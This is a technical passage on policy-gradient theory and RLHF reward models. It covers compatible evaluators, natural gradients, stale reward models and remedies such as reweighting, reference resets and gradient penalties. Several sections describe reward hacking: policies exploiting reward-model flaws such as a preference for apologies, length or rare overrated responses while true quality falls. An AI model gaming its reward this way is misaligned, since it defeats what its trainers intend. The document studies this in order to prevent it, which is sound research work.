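The matrix on the left is the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how quickly the policy's probabilities change as its parameters move. If F is invertible, the fitted weights are

w = F⁻¹ g.

Kakade's *A Natural Policy Gradient* identifies this vector as the natural gradient. The ordinary gradient is the direction of steepest ascent when step length is measured by how far the parameters move, and the natural gradient is the steepest direction when it is measured by how much the policy's probabilities change. In the running example, F is 2/3 and g is 1/3, so the natural gradient is 1/2, the same as the fitted weight.

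The trainer can therefore add a multiple of w to the policy's parameters without scoring any responses. Kakade shows that a small step of size η changes each probability to approximately

π(y) (1 + η f_w(y)).

In the example, a step with η = 0.3 moves θ to 0.15. The formula predicts probabilities of 0.383, 0.333 and 0.283 for A, B and C, and the true values are 0.384, 0.331 and 0.285. So the evaluator's scores accurately predict how the policy will change, even though they are inaccurate estimates of the advantage.

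When F is positive definite, gᵀF⁻¹g > 0, so the natural gradient has a positive inner product with g and a small enough step along it raises the true reward. It can also be much faster than the ordinary gradient. In a problem with two states, Kakade found that the ordinary gradient got stuck at an average reward of 1 when 2 was possible. It gave little weight to the better state because the policy rarely went there, and its early updates reduced the probability of being there to about 10⁻⁷. The natural gradient reached the best policy ten million times sooner. In Tetris, the natural gradient did drastically better than the ordinary gradient, and its performance didn't later collapse, as it did for a method that jumped straight to the actions its evaluator rated highest.

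*Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) proves that subtracting any baseline from the reward does not change the fitted weights w. One of the paper's algorithms learns w gradually and uses it as the update, which avoids computing the Fisher information matrix F or its inverse. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, F would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, while w has 8 billion.

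### A compatible evaluator adds no information about the reward

To fit even a crude evaluator that satisfies the theorem, the trainer needs true rewards on the policy's own responses. These rewards are enough to estimate the gradient directly. Williams's REINFORCE algorithm does this by multiplying each observed reward by the score function of its response and averaging the products. Sutton and colleagues wanted a learned evaluator because REINFORCE learns slowly, so it matters whether fitting an evaluator improves on REINFORCE.

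If the trainer fits the evaluator and uses it on the same batch, it does not. Take n responses with rewards r_1, …, r_n and score functions s_1, …, s_n. Least squares on this batch gives weights that satisfy

Σ s_i (r_i − wᵀs_i) = 0.

Rearranging and dividing by n gives

(1/n) Σ s_i (wᵀs_i) = (1/n) Σ s_i r_i.

The left side is the gradient estimate from the evaluator's scores, and the right side is the REINFORCE estimate. The two are equal on every batch, so they have the same sampling noise. Suppose the policy in the running example writes A, A, B and C. REINFORCE estimates the gradient as (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, which is too high. The fitted weight is 2/3, so the evaluator's estimate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0 + 2/3)/4, which is also 0.5.

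Starting from an existing evaluator h and fitting w to its errors still gives the REINFORCE estimate, because the correction removes whatever h contributed. Fitting a constant together with w, then leaving the constant out of the update, gives REINFORCE with that constant as its baseline. In a language model, w has far more entries than a batch has responses, so least squares can usually reproduce every observed reward exactly, which makes the evaluator just a copy of the batch's rewards.

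Any advantage must come from applying the fit to other responses. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that a critic whose weights are reset at the start of every episode is closely related to REINFORCE and does no real value learning. Their critic keeps its weights, so its current estimate also draws on past episodes. As long as the policy changes slowly, rewards from recent episodes are still useful, and reusing them reduces noise but adds some bias.

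A trainer can also fit the evaluator on a few responses with known rewards and apply it to many responses without them. In the running example, suppose the trainer checks m responses, fits w and a constant to their rewards, and averages the evaluator's gradient over an unlimited supply of unchecked responses. For large m, the resulting gradient estimate has a variance of about 0.019/m. REINFORCE on the checked responses alone, with their average reward as the baseline, has a variance of 0.074/m, four times as much. The unchecked responses supply no information about the reward, but they remove the noise that comes from which responses the trainer happened to check. This works because the example has only one weight to fit. With billions of weights and a few hundred checked responses, the data leave most of w undetermined.

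### How many errors are harmless

The theorem constructs one evaluator with an orthogonal error. A trainer who already has an evaluator will want to know which of its errors are orthogonal. Since the evaluator stays fixed during a step, the bias is

b = E[ s(y) e(y) ] = ∇E[ e(y) ],

the gradient of the policy's average error. An error is harmless exactly when no small change in the parameters would alter its average, to first order. If the policy can raise its scores by making a mistake of the evaluator's more common, the mistake biases the gradient.

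For a prompt with N possible responses, an error is a list of N numbers. Orthogonality puts one linear equation on this list for each policy parameter, though some of these equations may follow from others. If k of them are independent, the harmless errors form a space of N − k dimensions. The number k is also the dimension of the score function's span.

Consider a softmax policy with a free parameter for every response. The score function's entry for response i is 1 − π(i) if the policy writes i and −π(i) otherwise. Take any function u(y) whose average under the policy is zero, and use its own values as weights on these entries. The weighted sum at response y is

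u(y) − Σ π(i) u(i) = u(y).

The span therefore contains every function with an average of zero, so k = N − 1. The only harmless errors left are the constants, which form one dimension. For this policy, an evaluator gives the exact gradient only if it gets every difference in reward between responses right.

The running example has three responses and one parameter, so its harmless errors form a two-dimensional space. At θ = 0, the error on B can be anything, and the errors on A and C must be equal. A policy with 10 parameters and 1,000 possible responses has at least 990 dimensions of harmless errors.

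Such a policy also cannot respond to true rewards in those dimensions. At θ = 0, no small change in θ makes B more likely relative to the average of A and C, so a higher score for B has no effect on the policy gradient, whether or not the score is correct.

Restrictions across prompts work the same way. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) studies policies that sort states into groups and must act identically within each group. A least-squares evaluator that is constant within each group then adds no error to the policy gradient. For example, suppose a policy must respond identically to two equally common prompts, and the same answer is worth 1 on one and 0 on the other. An evaluator that scores the answer 0.5 on both is wrong each time, but the policy gradient is still correct because it depends only on the answer's average value across the two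 prompts.

A judge's errors can bias a language model's policy gradient even though most possible errors would not. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so even a policy with a trillion parameters leaves almost every dimension of the error harmless. But real judges' errors are not spread evenly over these dimensions. A judge may prefer long answers, confident wording or bulleted lists, and a language model can easily produce more of each. The average error then changes with the policy's parameters, which biases the gradient.

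Random errors do much less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a prompt has N equally likely responses, and the evaluator's error on each is drawn once, independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared length of the bias is then E‖s(y)‖²/N. This bias is usually small when there are thousands of plausible responses, but the errors cancel less as the policy concentrates on a few.

### Fitting on responses from another policy

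The least-squares fit has to use the current policy's distribution. In the running example, add 1 to every true reward, which makes them (2, 1, 1) and leaves the true gradient at 1/3. Suppose the trainer fits the evaluator to old data in which 20 per cent of responses are A, 20 per cent are B and 60 per cent are C. The fitted weight is

w = (0.2·2 − 0.6·1) / (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.25,

and the policy's gradient under this evaluator is −1/6, which points the wrong way. On the policy's own responses the offset would have cancelled. In the old data C is three times as common as A, so the fit attributes some of the offset to the feature that separates them. Fitting a constant as well as w largely repairs this, giving a gradient of 0.29. It is still too small, because the part of the reward that the feature cannot express is orthogonal to it under the current policy but not under the old one.

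Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, analyse training that uses only data collected beforehand. Their method regresses the advantage on the score function by least squares and uses the fitted weights as the policy update, which makes it a form of natural gradient. They compare the resulting policy with any other whose behaviour the data cover well. If the score function can express the advantage exactly, the performance gap can shrink towards zero with more data and more updates, apart from errors in the critic. Otherwise, their guarantee includes a term proportional to √(Cε) that more data do not reduce. Here ε bounds the mean squared error of the best fit, and C bounds how much more often the comparison policy takes an action than that action appears in the data.

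An accurate evaluator does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues construct two tasks that share a policy class and prove that, even with infinite data and an exact critic, any update based only on statistics of the offline data must do badly on at least one of them. The states share parameters, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another, and one cannot tell from the data how much each state will matter to the policy being sought.

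### Versions for other kinds of training

Some policies for continuous control choose a single action, such as a motor torque, instead of a distribution. Silver, Lever and colleagues, in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show that the policy gradient then depends on the slope of the expected future reward with respect to the action. For a state x, an action a(x) and an expected future reward Q, it is the average of

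∇_θ a(x) ∇_a Q(x, a), evaluated at a = a(x).

Their version of the theorem therefore requires the critic's slope to equal ∇_θ a(x)ᵀw, and w to minimise the squared error in the slope rather than in the value. The proof is otherwise the same, but the condition is harder to meet because a trainer observes rewards and not their slopes. A critic with accurate values can still have very inaccurate slopes. If its error is 0.01 sin(1000a), its values are off by at most 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 10.

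Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, avoid slopes altogether. They compare the critic's values at the chosen action and at randomly perturbed actions nearby. Their bound on the gradient's error is proportional to

ε/δ + Gδ,

where ε is the critic's root-mean-square error at the perturbed actions, δ is the size of the perturbation, and G limits how fast the true slope can change. A small perturbation magnifies the critic's errors, and a large one blurs the slope. If ε did not depend on δ, the best choice would make the sum 2√(εG), so halving the bound would take a critic four times as accurate. On standard simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat the leading alternatives.

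Trust-region methods, which limit how far the policy can move on one batch, raise a different difficulty. They sample responses from an old policy π and make several updates towards a new policy π′ by maximising the surrogate objective

E_π[ ρ(y) A(y) ], with ρ(y) = π′(y)/π(y),

where A(y) is the advantage. The gradient of this objective is E_π[ρ(y) s′(y) A(y)], where s′ is the new policy's score function. At the first update the two policies coincide and the original theorem applies. Afterwards, the evaluator's error must be orthogonal to ρs′ instead of s. A trainer can restore this by refitting with s′ as the features and weighting each squared error by ρ.

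Clipping, which many of these methods use, can undo the cancellation. It drops a response from the update once the response's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. If A in the running example drops out while C stays, equal errors on the two no longer cancel, so even an error that is the same for every response can bias the update.

*Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) instead gives a condition under which an inexact critic can still guarantee policy improvement through a surrogate objective. The estimated gradient must be larger than the critic's error, with each measured on a scale that the surrogate determines. This resembles the earlier requirement that the bias be shorter than the true gradient. But the critic's error is measured over actions rather than over the policy's parameters, so it can include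 errors that would cancel in the policy gradient.

A recommender system chooses one item from a changing list of candidates. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradients for Contextual Recommendations*, treat the case where the reward depends only on the chosen item's description c. The expected reward then depends on the policy only through p(c), the probability of choosing an item with description c, averaged over the other candidates that might appear beside it. With m candidates, the gradient is

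m E[ R(c) ∇p(c) ],

where R(c) is the reward. The compatibility argument carries over if p takes the policy's place. An evaluator with features ∇log p(c), fitted by least squares to the items the system actually chooses, has an error that cancels from this gradient. It can score each item without knowing what else was on the list. The practical obstacle is computing p, and Pan and colleagues restrict the policy to a form for which they can estimate it by sampling alternative candidates.

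*Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms* (Tamar and Mannor, 2013) extends compatible features to objectives that depend on both the mean and the variance of the return.

### Why ordinary deep critics do not qualify

A typical deep critic has its own weights, and its gradient with respect to them is not the policy's score function. If training reaches a stationary point of the squared error, the critic's error is orthogonal to the critic's own gradient features. This is enough to make the error cancel in the policy gradient only if the span of those features happens to contain the components of the score function.

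Sharing layers between the policy and the critic helps only partly. Suppose both apply a final linear layer to the same features of the prompt and response, and the critic can also fit a constant for each prompt. The score function of the policy's final layer is then those features minus their average, so a least-squares critic's error is orthogonal to it. But the critic's final layer may not be able to express the score functions of the policy's earlier layers, so the error may not cancel in their gradients.

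*Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) describes an exception in which the policy and the critic have matching network designs and the same initial weights. It proves that the critic's gradient equals the score function when the networks are sufficiently wide. Ordinary critics lack the matched design, and their networks aren't guaranteed to be wide enough.

Training also misses the least-squares fit in practice, because trainers usually stop after a few optimisation steps, often reuse responses from earlier policies, and fit critics partly to the critics' own later predictions. Bhatnagar and colleagues calculate the bias that this last practice causes when a linear critic predicts the value of each state. The bias is the average difference between the gradient of the critic's prediction for a state and the gradient of the value implied by the next reward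 and the critic's next prediction, both taken with respect to the policy's parameters. It can therefore persist even after the critic has converged. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (2024) uses compatible features to remove the error due to the critic's limited form, but the critic still has to learn the right weights.

In principle, a trainer could keep the deep network as h and add a fitted correction wᵀs(y), which would make the evaluator compatible at the current policy whatever the network's errors. But fitting the correction requires true rewards on fresh responses after every update, and a trainer doesn't have these when the evaluator is a reward model fitted to human preferences.

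## Keeping an RLHF reward model right as the policy changes

The compatibility theorem requires true rewards on the current policy's responses. *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) extends the theorem to an objective that penalises risk, but still requires a critic that minimises the squared distance to the true action values. A critic's trainer has the true rewards, so each new batch can correct the critic's errors. In RLHF, a reward model replaces the true rewards. The trainer usually fits this model once, before the policy starts to change, so its errors aren't corrected during policy training.

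A reward model does not meet the theorem's conditions in three ways. Its features are not the policy's score function, its data come from an earlier policy, and it is trained with a logistic loss on pairs of responses instead of squared error on rewards.

### Features that differ from the policy's

A reward model is normally a separate network from the policy. For example, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, train a policy with 410 million parameters using reward models with 70 million and 160 million. Fitting such a reward model does not necessarily remove the errors that bias the policy gradient, and the same is true of an ordinary deep critic.

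On paper the repair is the same too: keep the network as h and add a fitted term wᵀs(y). Nobody has to compute the whole score function for every response. Since wᵀs(y) is the slope of log π(y) as the parameters move along w, two evaluations of the log-probability approximate it:

wᵀs(y) ≈ [ log π_{θ+εw}(y) − log π_θ(y) ] / ε.

The log-ratio of two nearby policies is therefore a reward model with the right features, a fact that some popular training methods use.

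*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) into the reward model during training. This is only a partial fix, for the same reason that sharing layers between a policy and a critic is, and nothing forces the fit to be orthogonal. The paper's motivating example is a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

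### Data from an earlier policy

The three-response example shows how an evaluator with fixed scores can become outdated as the policy changes. The true rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and the evaluator scores them 1, 3 and 0. At θ = 0, the evaluator's error is orthogonal to s(y), so the least-squares correction wᵀs(y) is zero and the evaluator is already fully fitted by the theorem's standard.

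Now let the policy move to θ = ln 2, about 0.69, and keep the scores.

| Response | Probability | Score function | True reward | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/7 | 4/7 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2/7 | −3/7 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1/7 | −10/7 | 0 | 0 |

The true gradient is (4/7)(4/7) = 16/49. The evaluator's gradient is

16/49 + (2/7)(−3/7)(3) = 16/49 − 18/49 = −2/49,

which points the wrong way. At θ = 0, B's feature equalled the policy's average, so its score had no influence. The average has since risen to 3/7, B is below it, and overrating B has become a reason to lower θ.

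A policy that trains on these scores from θ = 0 improves at first, then stalls near θ = 0.60, where A has probability 0.54. If it trained on the true rewards, A's probability would keep rising towards 1. A policy that starts at θ = ln 2 gets worse when trained on these scores, as A's probability falls from 0.57 to 0.54.

Refitting at ln 2 gives a correction of

w = E[s(r − f)] / E[s²] = (18/49) / (26/49) = 9/13,

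and new scores of about 1.40, 2.70 and −0.99. These still put B first by a wide margin, but their gradient is exactly 16/49. Staying right during a run therefore does not require an evaluator to become accurate, only to be refitted as the policy moves.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model trained on preference labels for the first policy's responses usually gives later policies a wrong gradient, however many labels the trainer collects. With unlimited labels, training finds the best reward model for the first policy's responses, but a different one is usually best for a later policy's responses. The exception is a reward model that can represent human preferences exactly, because one setting of its weights is then best for every policy. Ackermann et al. assume that no practical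 reward model can do this.

### A logistic loss on pairs

Annotators give preferences, so the trainer minimises a logistic loss. The effect of this loss on the policy gradient follows from the compatibility argument with one change. I derived this result rather than quoting a theorem from a paper.

Let q(y, y′) be the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, so that q(y, y′) + q(y′, y) = 1. The reward model f_w(y) = h(y) + wᵀs(y) predicts

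q̂(y, y′) = σ( f_w(y) − f_w(y′) ).

Draw both responses independently from the current policy and minimise the expected logistic loss over w. At the minimum its derivative is zero:

E[ (q − q̂)(s(y) − s(y′)) ] = 0.

Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of q − q̂, so the two halves of this average are equal, and each must be zero:

E[ (q − q̂) s(y) ] = 0, or E[ s(y) q(y, y′) ] = E[ s(y) q̂(y, y′) ].

The errors in win probability are orthogonal to the score function. The average of s(y) q(y, y′) is the gradient of the rate at which annotators prefer the policy's responses to those of a frozen copy of the current policy. So if the trainer scores each response by its predicted probability of beating a random response from the current policy, the update follows the exact gradient of that win rate. In a GRPO group, this means replacing each raw score with the response's average predicted win probability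 against the others. The argument does not assume that annotators have a consistent reward in mind, and their preferences may even be cyclic.

In the running example at θ = 0, suppose annotators choose according to the true rewards 1, 0, 0 through the logistic function, and that h is zero. The fitted weight is then 0.489.

| Comparison | Annotators | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.731 | 0.620 |
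| A beats C | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| B beats C | 0.500 | 0.620 |

Every prediction is wrong, and both columns give a win-rate gradient of 0.077.

The guarantee does not cover the raw scores, which most trainers use. Here the raw-score gradient is 0.326 and the true-reward gradient is 0.333, so the difference is harmless. When the difference z between two rewards is small, σ(z) is nearly ½ + z/4, so the win-rate gradient is about a quarter of the reward gradient and it matters little which the trainer follows. When rewards are far apart, maximizing the win rate can conflict with maximizing the average reward. Suppose a careful style of answer always gets a reward of 1, while a risky style gets 0 three-quarters of the time and 5 otherwise. The risky style has the higher average, 1.25, but annotators prefer the careful one in 55 per cent of comparisons, so a trainer who wants average reward should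 not follow the win rate.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch and corrects it by changing how response pairs are sampled. To first order, an error in the gap between two scores changes the win probability by that error times the slope σ′ of the logistic function, so errors barely affect the loss on pairs where one response is very likely to win. The scheme draws some pairs from the policy itself. For the others, it draws one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high scores and one from a version tilted towards low scores. In its exact form, the scheme samples each pair in proportion to 1/σ′, which cancels the slope. The gradient of the preference loss then matches that of the true objective up to a second-order error.

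They tested a simplified version with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and a strong reward model in place of the annotators. In the second round of training, average reward reached −9.80, compared with −10.16 under ordinary sampling, and the policy drifted less from its starting point. The simplified version matched the final reward of the other sampling methods about halfway through, which saved around 40 per cent of the labels.

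Logistic loss can also inflate a reward model's scores when labels are scarce. Once the model orders every labelled pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so the scores grow until training stops. A term wᵀs(y) with billions of weights can nearly always order a few thousand pairs correctly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, warn that a reward model's error can grow without bound even when its preference loss is perfectly minimised. Some of that error is an arbitrary offset on each prompt, which cancels, but the inflated gaps between scores remain. Converting those gaps to win probabilities at least keeps them between 0 and 1.

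### Methods that build the reward out of the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward and minimises the logistic loss, where π_ref is the starting policy and β sets how strongly the policy is held near it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that near the starting policy this implicit reward is approximately β s(y)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ are the starting parameters and s(y) is the score function at θ₀. DPO therefore approximately fits a linear reward model with features s(y), and the fitted weights θ − θ₀ are also the policy update.

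The derivation above applies if the pairs come from the starting policy. The logistic loss is convex in w, and its negative gradient at w = 0 is twice the win-rate gradient. The fitted w therefore has a positive inner product with the win-rate gradient, so a small enough update raises the win rate against the starting policy.

Real preference data seldom have that balance, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO's result depends on which pairs annotators label. Their counterexample also has three responses and one parameter, and it assumes infinitely many perfectly accurate labels. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the labelled pairs compare the first response with the third, the first one wins, so θ rises and the second response, which is the best, becomes less likely. At θ = 0.3 the average reward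 has fallen from 2 to 1.92. Equal numbers of all three pairs would have moved θ in the right direction.

AuxDPO modifies DPO by adding auxiliary variables to the implicit reward, in directions that don't change the policy RLHF would reach. These variables absorb the part of the preferences that the policy cannot express, so it no longer distorts how the policy fits the rest. AuxDPO outperformed DPO in the paper's language-model experiments.

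REBEL, a related algorithm, uses squared error. It samples two responses from the current policy and regresses the difference in their rewards on the difference in their log-probability ratios between the new policy and the current one. For a small step, this log ratio is s(y)ᵀ times the change in parameters, so the regression is the compatible fit and its solution is a multiple of the natural gradient, F⁻¹g. If the rewards are true, REBEL meets the conditions on features, data and loss. If they come from a reward model, REBEL computes the natural gradient of that model's scores, including their bias.

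Tying the reward to the policy's features can keep the policy from improving. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a three-response example in which DPO learns a constant implicit reward and the policy stays at its starting point. A separate reward model with a richer form learns that one response is worse than the other two, and the policy trained on it does strictly better. Score-function features give the reward model enough information for the next policy update, but not for training that moves the policy far from where it started.

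### Low training error, high regret

Most RLHF runs keep the reward model frozen while the policy changes, so the practical question is what an accurate reward model at the start of training guarantees about the final policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) measure the outcome by regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best achievable reward, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best achievable reward. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below ε leads to regret below a chosen limit L.

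Any data distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if the reward model's average error, ε, is small enough. But in their bound, ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and the bound is tight up to a factor of √2. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so no test set could confirm that the error is small enough. For any realistic ε, the data is unsafe if there is a bad policy whose responses are rare in it, because a reward model can overrate those responses and still have a tiny average error. In their example, a chatbot's reward model has learned to reject harmful answers but has hardly seen any in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

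The usual protection is the KL penalty, which subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the reward. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under a reference policy, usually the starting one. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. An error of e in a response's score therefore multiplies its relative probability by exp(e/λ). An error of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

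Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive from this an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on a wrong reward model, and the error enters it only through that exponential. The stale evaluator with scores 1, 3, 0 shows the effect on a policy that starts at 1/3 for each response and can set each probability freely:

| λ | Probability of A, true reward | Probability of A, evaluator | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
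| 10 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Even with the heaviest penalty, A's probability ends below its starting value of 0.33. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not reverse the direction.

A KL penalty is also weak protection against rare mistakes. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it overrates by e. If the reference policy writes that response with probability p, the trained policy writes it half the time once e reaches λ ln((1 − p)/p), where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. With p at one in a million and λ = 0.05, an error of only 0.69 is enough, and it adds less than a millionth to the average error on the reference policy's responses. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that, even with a KL penalty, a reference policy's own responses are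 unsafe training data if, for every prompt, some bad response is rare enough.

Guarantees for policies trained on an imperfect reward model weaken as the policy is allowed to move further from the reference policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that if the reward model's scores are bounded by R′, a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight λ stays within a KL divergence of 2R′/λ from the reference. Its shortfall in true reward is then at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses. C measures how well the reference policy covers the responses of any policy within that distance. Halving λ doubles the KL limit, and C can grow very quickly with it. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study a small neural reward model on Gaussian data. Lowering λ brings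 the policy closer to the highest rewards but amplifies the reward model's errors exponentially, so only a limited range of λ works. The range is narrower when the trainer has to use an imperfect reward model to decide which regions to fit most carefully.

These results describe policies that optimise the reward model perfectly, and the unsafe cases also require the reward model to have an unlucky flaw. Fluri and colleagues say they do not know how often training produces such a flaw. A policy gradient also cannot reinforce a response that the policy never samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close real optimisers come to perfect optimisation on a summarising task and a safety task. Two common policy-gradient methods, GRPO and PPO (which uses a critic and clipped updates), obtained only a fraction of the reward gain possible at each KL divergence, while picking the best of N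 samples came close to the limit. The theory therefore shows that low training error does not guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise, but it does not show that a typical run will go badly.

### Reweighting the old labels

An annotator's verdict on an old pair of responses is still valid after the policy has moved. What has changed is how often such pairs occur. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama therefore refit the reward model on the original labels and weight each pair by

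π(y) π(y′) / ( π₁(y) π₁(y′) ),

where π₁ is the policy that produced the data. No new responses or labels are necessary. In the running example the weights on single responses are 12/7, 6/7 and 3/7, and a weighted least-squares fit to the old data recovers the 9/13 correction exactly.

With language models, the weights become very large. If each token of a 100-token response has become twice as likely, the response's weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The paper's bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight, so the experiments raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 10³⁰ into 1.07. They also reduce extreme weights further by using a mixture of the two policies in the denominator. At each refit, the trainer also moves the reference of the KL penalty to the current policy and restarts the critic.

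The tests use a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human annotators, and measure how often it prefers the policy's output to a reference response. When a 1-billion-parameter policy summarised Reddit posts, this rate was 62.9 per cent with ordinary PPO, 71.4 per cent with two stages of the method and 73.6 per cent with three. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the rate from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent. On a chatbot task the gains were 3 to 4 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labelling and evaluation, the rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

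Much of this improvement comes from moving the KL reference rather than from the reweighting. In a separate comparison, PPO reached 59.6 per cent. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5, and the full method reached 68.6 with two stages and 71.7 with three. Each figure comes from one random seed, and in the main experiment seeds differed by about 2 points. The weights were so flat that a larger effect from reweighting would be surprising. Reweighting is sound in theory, but these experiments support it less strongly than they support moving the reference.

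### Moving the reference and avoiding steep rewards

Moving the reference lets the policy drift further from the data the reward model was trained on, so its benefit is surprising. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found the same effect with GRPO, where periodically resetting the reference raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate on the Reddit summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. The best policy after i resets is the same as the best policy with the penalty weight lowered from λ to λ/i. But lowering the weight never matched the resets, so the benefit must come from the path the policy takes during training.

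Their explanation is that a policy trained for a long time between resets settles where the reward model's scores are flat, and that reward models are more accurate there. Steep changes in score, by contrast, are a sign of error. Suppose two nearly identical responses differ in score by more than K, while their true rewards can differ by at most a smaller amount d. The predicted win probability is then wrong by at least σ(K) − σ(d), and such pairs raise the preference loss by at least twice the square of that error, times their frequency. During training, the norm of the policy gradient rose and fell with the reward model's loss on freshly labelled responses.

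That suggests penalising the gradient's length directly. The trainer maximises the expected score minus a multiple of ‖ĝ‖² and drops the KL penalty. This adds little computation. In one set-up, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The chat rows below give win rates against reference answers, and the mathematics rows give accuracy, all in per cent.

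| Task, policy size and evaluator | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 1.5 billion, reward model | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3 billion, reward model | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics, 0.5 billion, answer checker | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion, judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the answer checker, the KL penalty hurt the smaller policy more than it helped, consistent with the recent practice of dropping the penalty when rewards come from rules. With the judge, training without a penalty collapsed. The researchers also repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter chat experiment with new reward models. The gradient penalty had its largest advantage with the least accurate reward model, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

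The theory assumes continuous responses and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption holds neatly for text. The method also does nothing about errors that are not steep, and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues say that it could favour a region that is flat but wrong. The running example has such a region at θ = 0.60, where the stale evaluator's expected score peaks and its gradient is zero, so a penalty on the gradient leaves the policy where it stalled.

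### Labelling fresh responses

New labels on the current policy's responses address the cause of staleness. Wolf and colleagues collected such labels over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and they fitted a new reward model and ran PPO against it. After one round, gold scores were negative for policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200, but after four rounds they stayed positive at that distance. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, but gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation also remained, in which the reward model's scores rise while true quality falls.

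The compatibility theorem implies fitting the reward model only to the newest responses, but in these experiments, pooling the labels from all rounds worked better. One likely reason is that each round had few labels. Another is that the best-performing runs restarted the policy from its original state every round, so the reward model had to be accurate throughout training, not only on responses from the end of the previous round. Runs that continued from the latest policy could not recover once that policy had overoptimised. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from averaging n reward models shrinks as 1/√n, but only if their errors average to zero, and models fitted to the same kind of old response are likely to make similar errors.

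An outdated reward model can still be worth keeping as a starting point. *Can RLHF Be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that picks the best of several imperfect reward models while collecting fresh preferences, without knowing the models' quality in advance. It adapts quickly to that model, so it loses little reward early on. Over T rounds, the total reward it loses grows roughly as √T, at a rate that does not depend on the usual measures of a problem's structural complexity.

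Updating the reward model on new responses without new labels from annotators is a weaker remedy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step on the current policy's responses. The model scores a group of responses, discards the ambiguous cases, and is trained to separate the responses it rated high from those it rated low. This keeps the data on-policy, but it replaces the annotators' preferences q in the orthogonality condition with the model's own ratings. If the model overrates apologies, its labels will too, and the update will reinforce the error.

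Because labels are expensive, their timing also matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares schedules of audits, which check some of the policy's responses against a gold reward during training and penalize the bad ones. With the expected penalty held fixed, frequent mild audits improved the quality of the responses, while rare severe ones barely changed it. The audits correct the policy directly instead of refitting the reward model, but the result also supports spreading a small labelling budget over the run.

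## Correcting a biased judge with a small set of trusted labels

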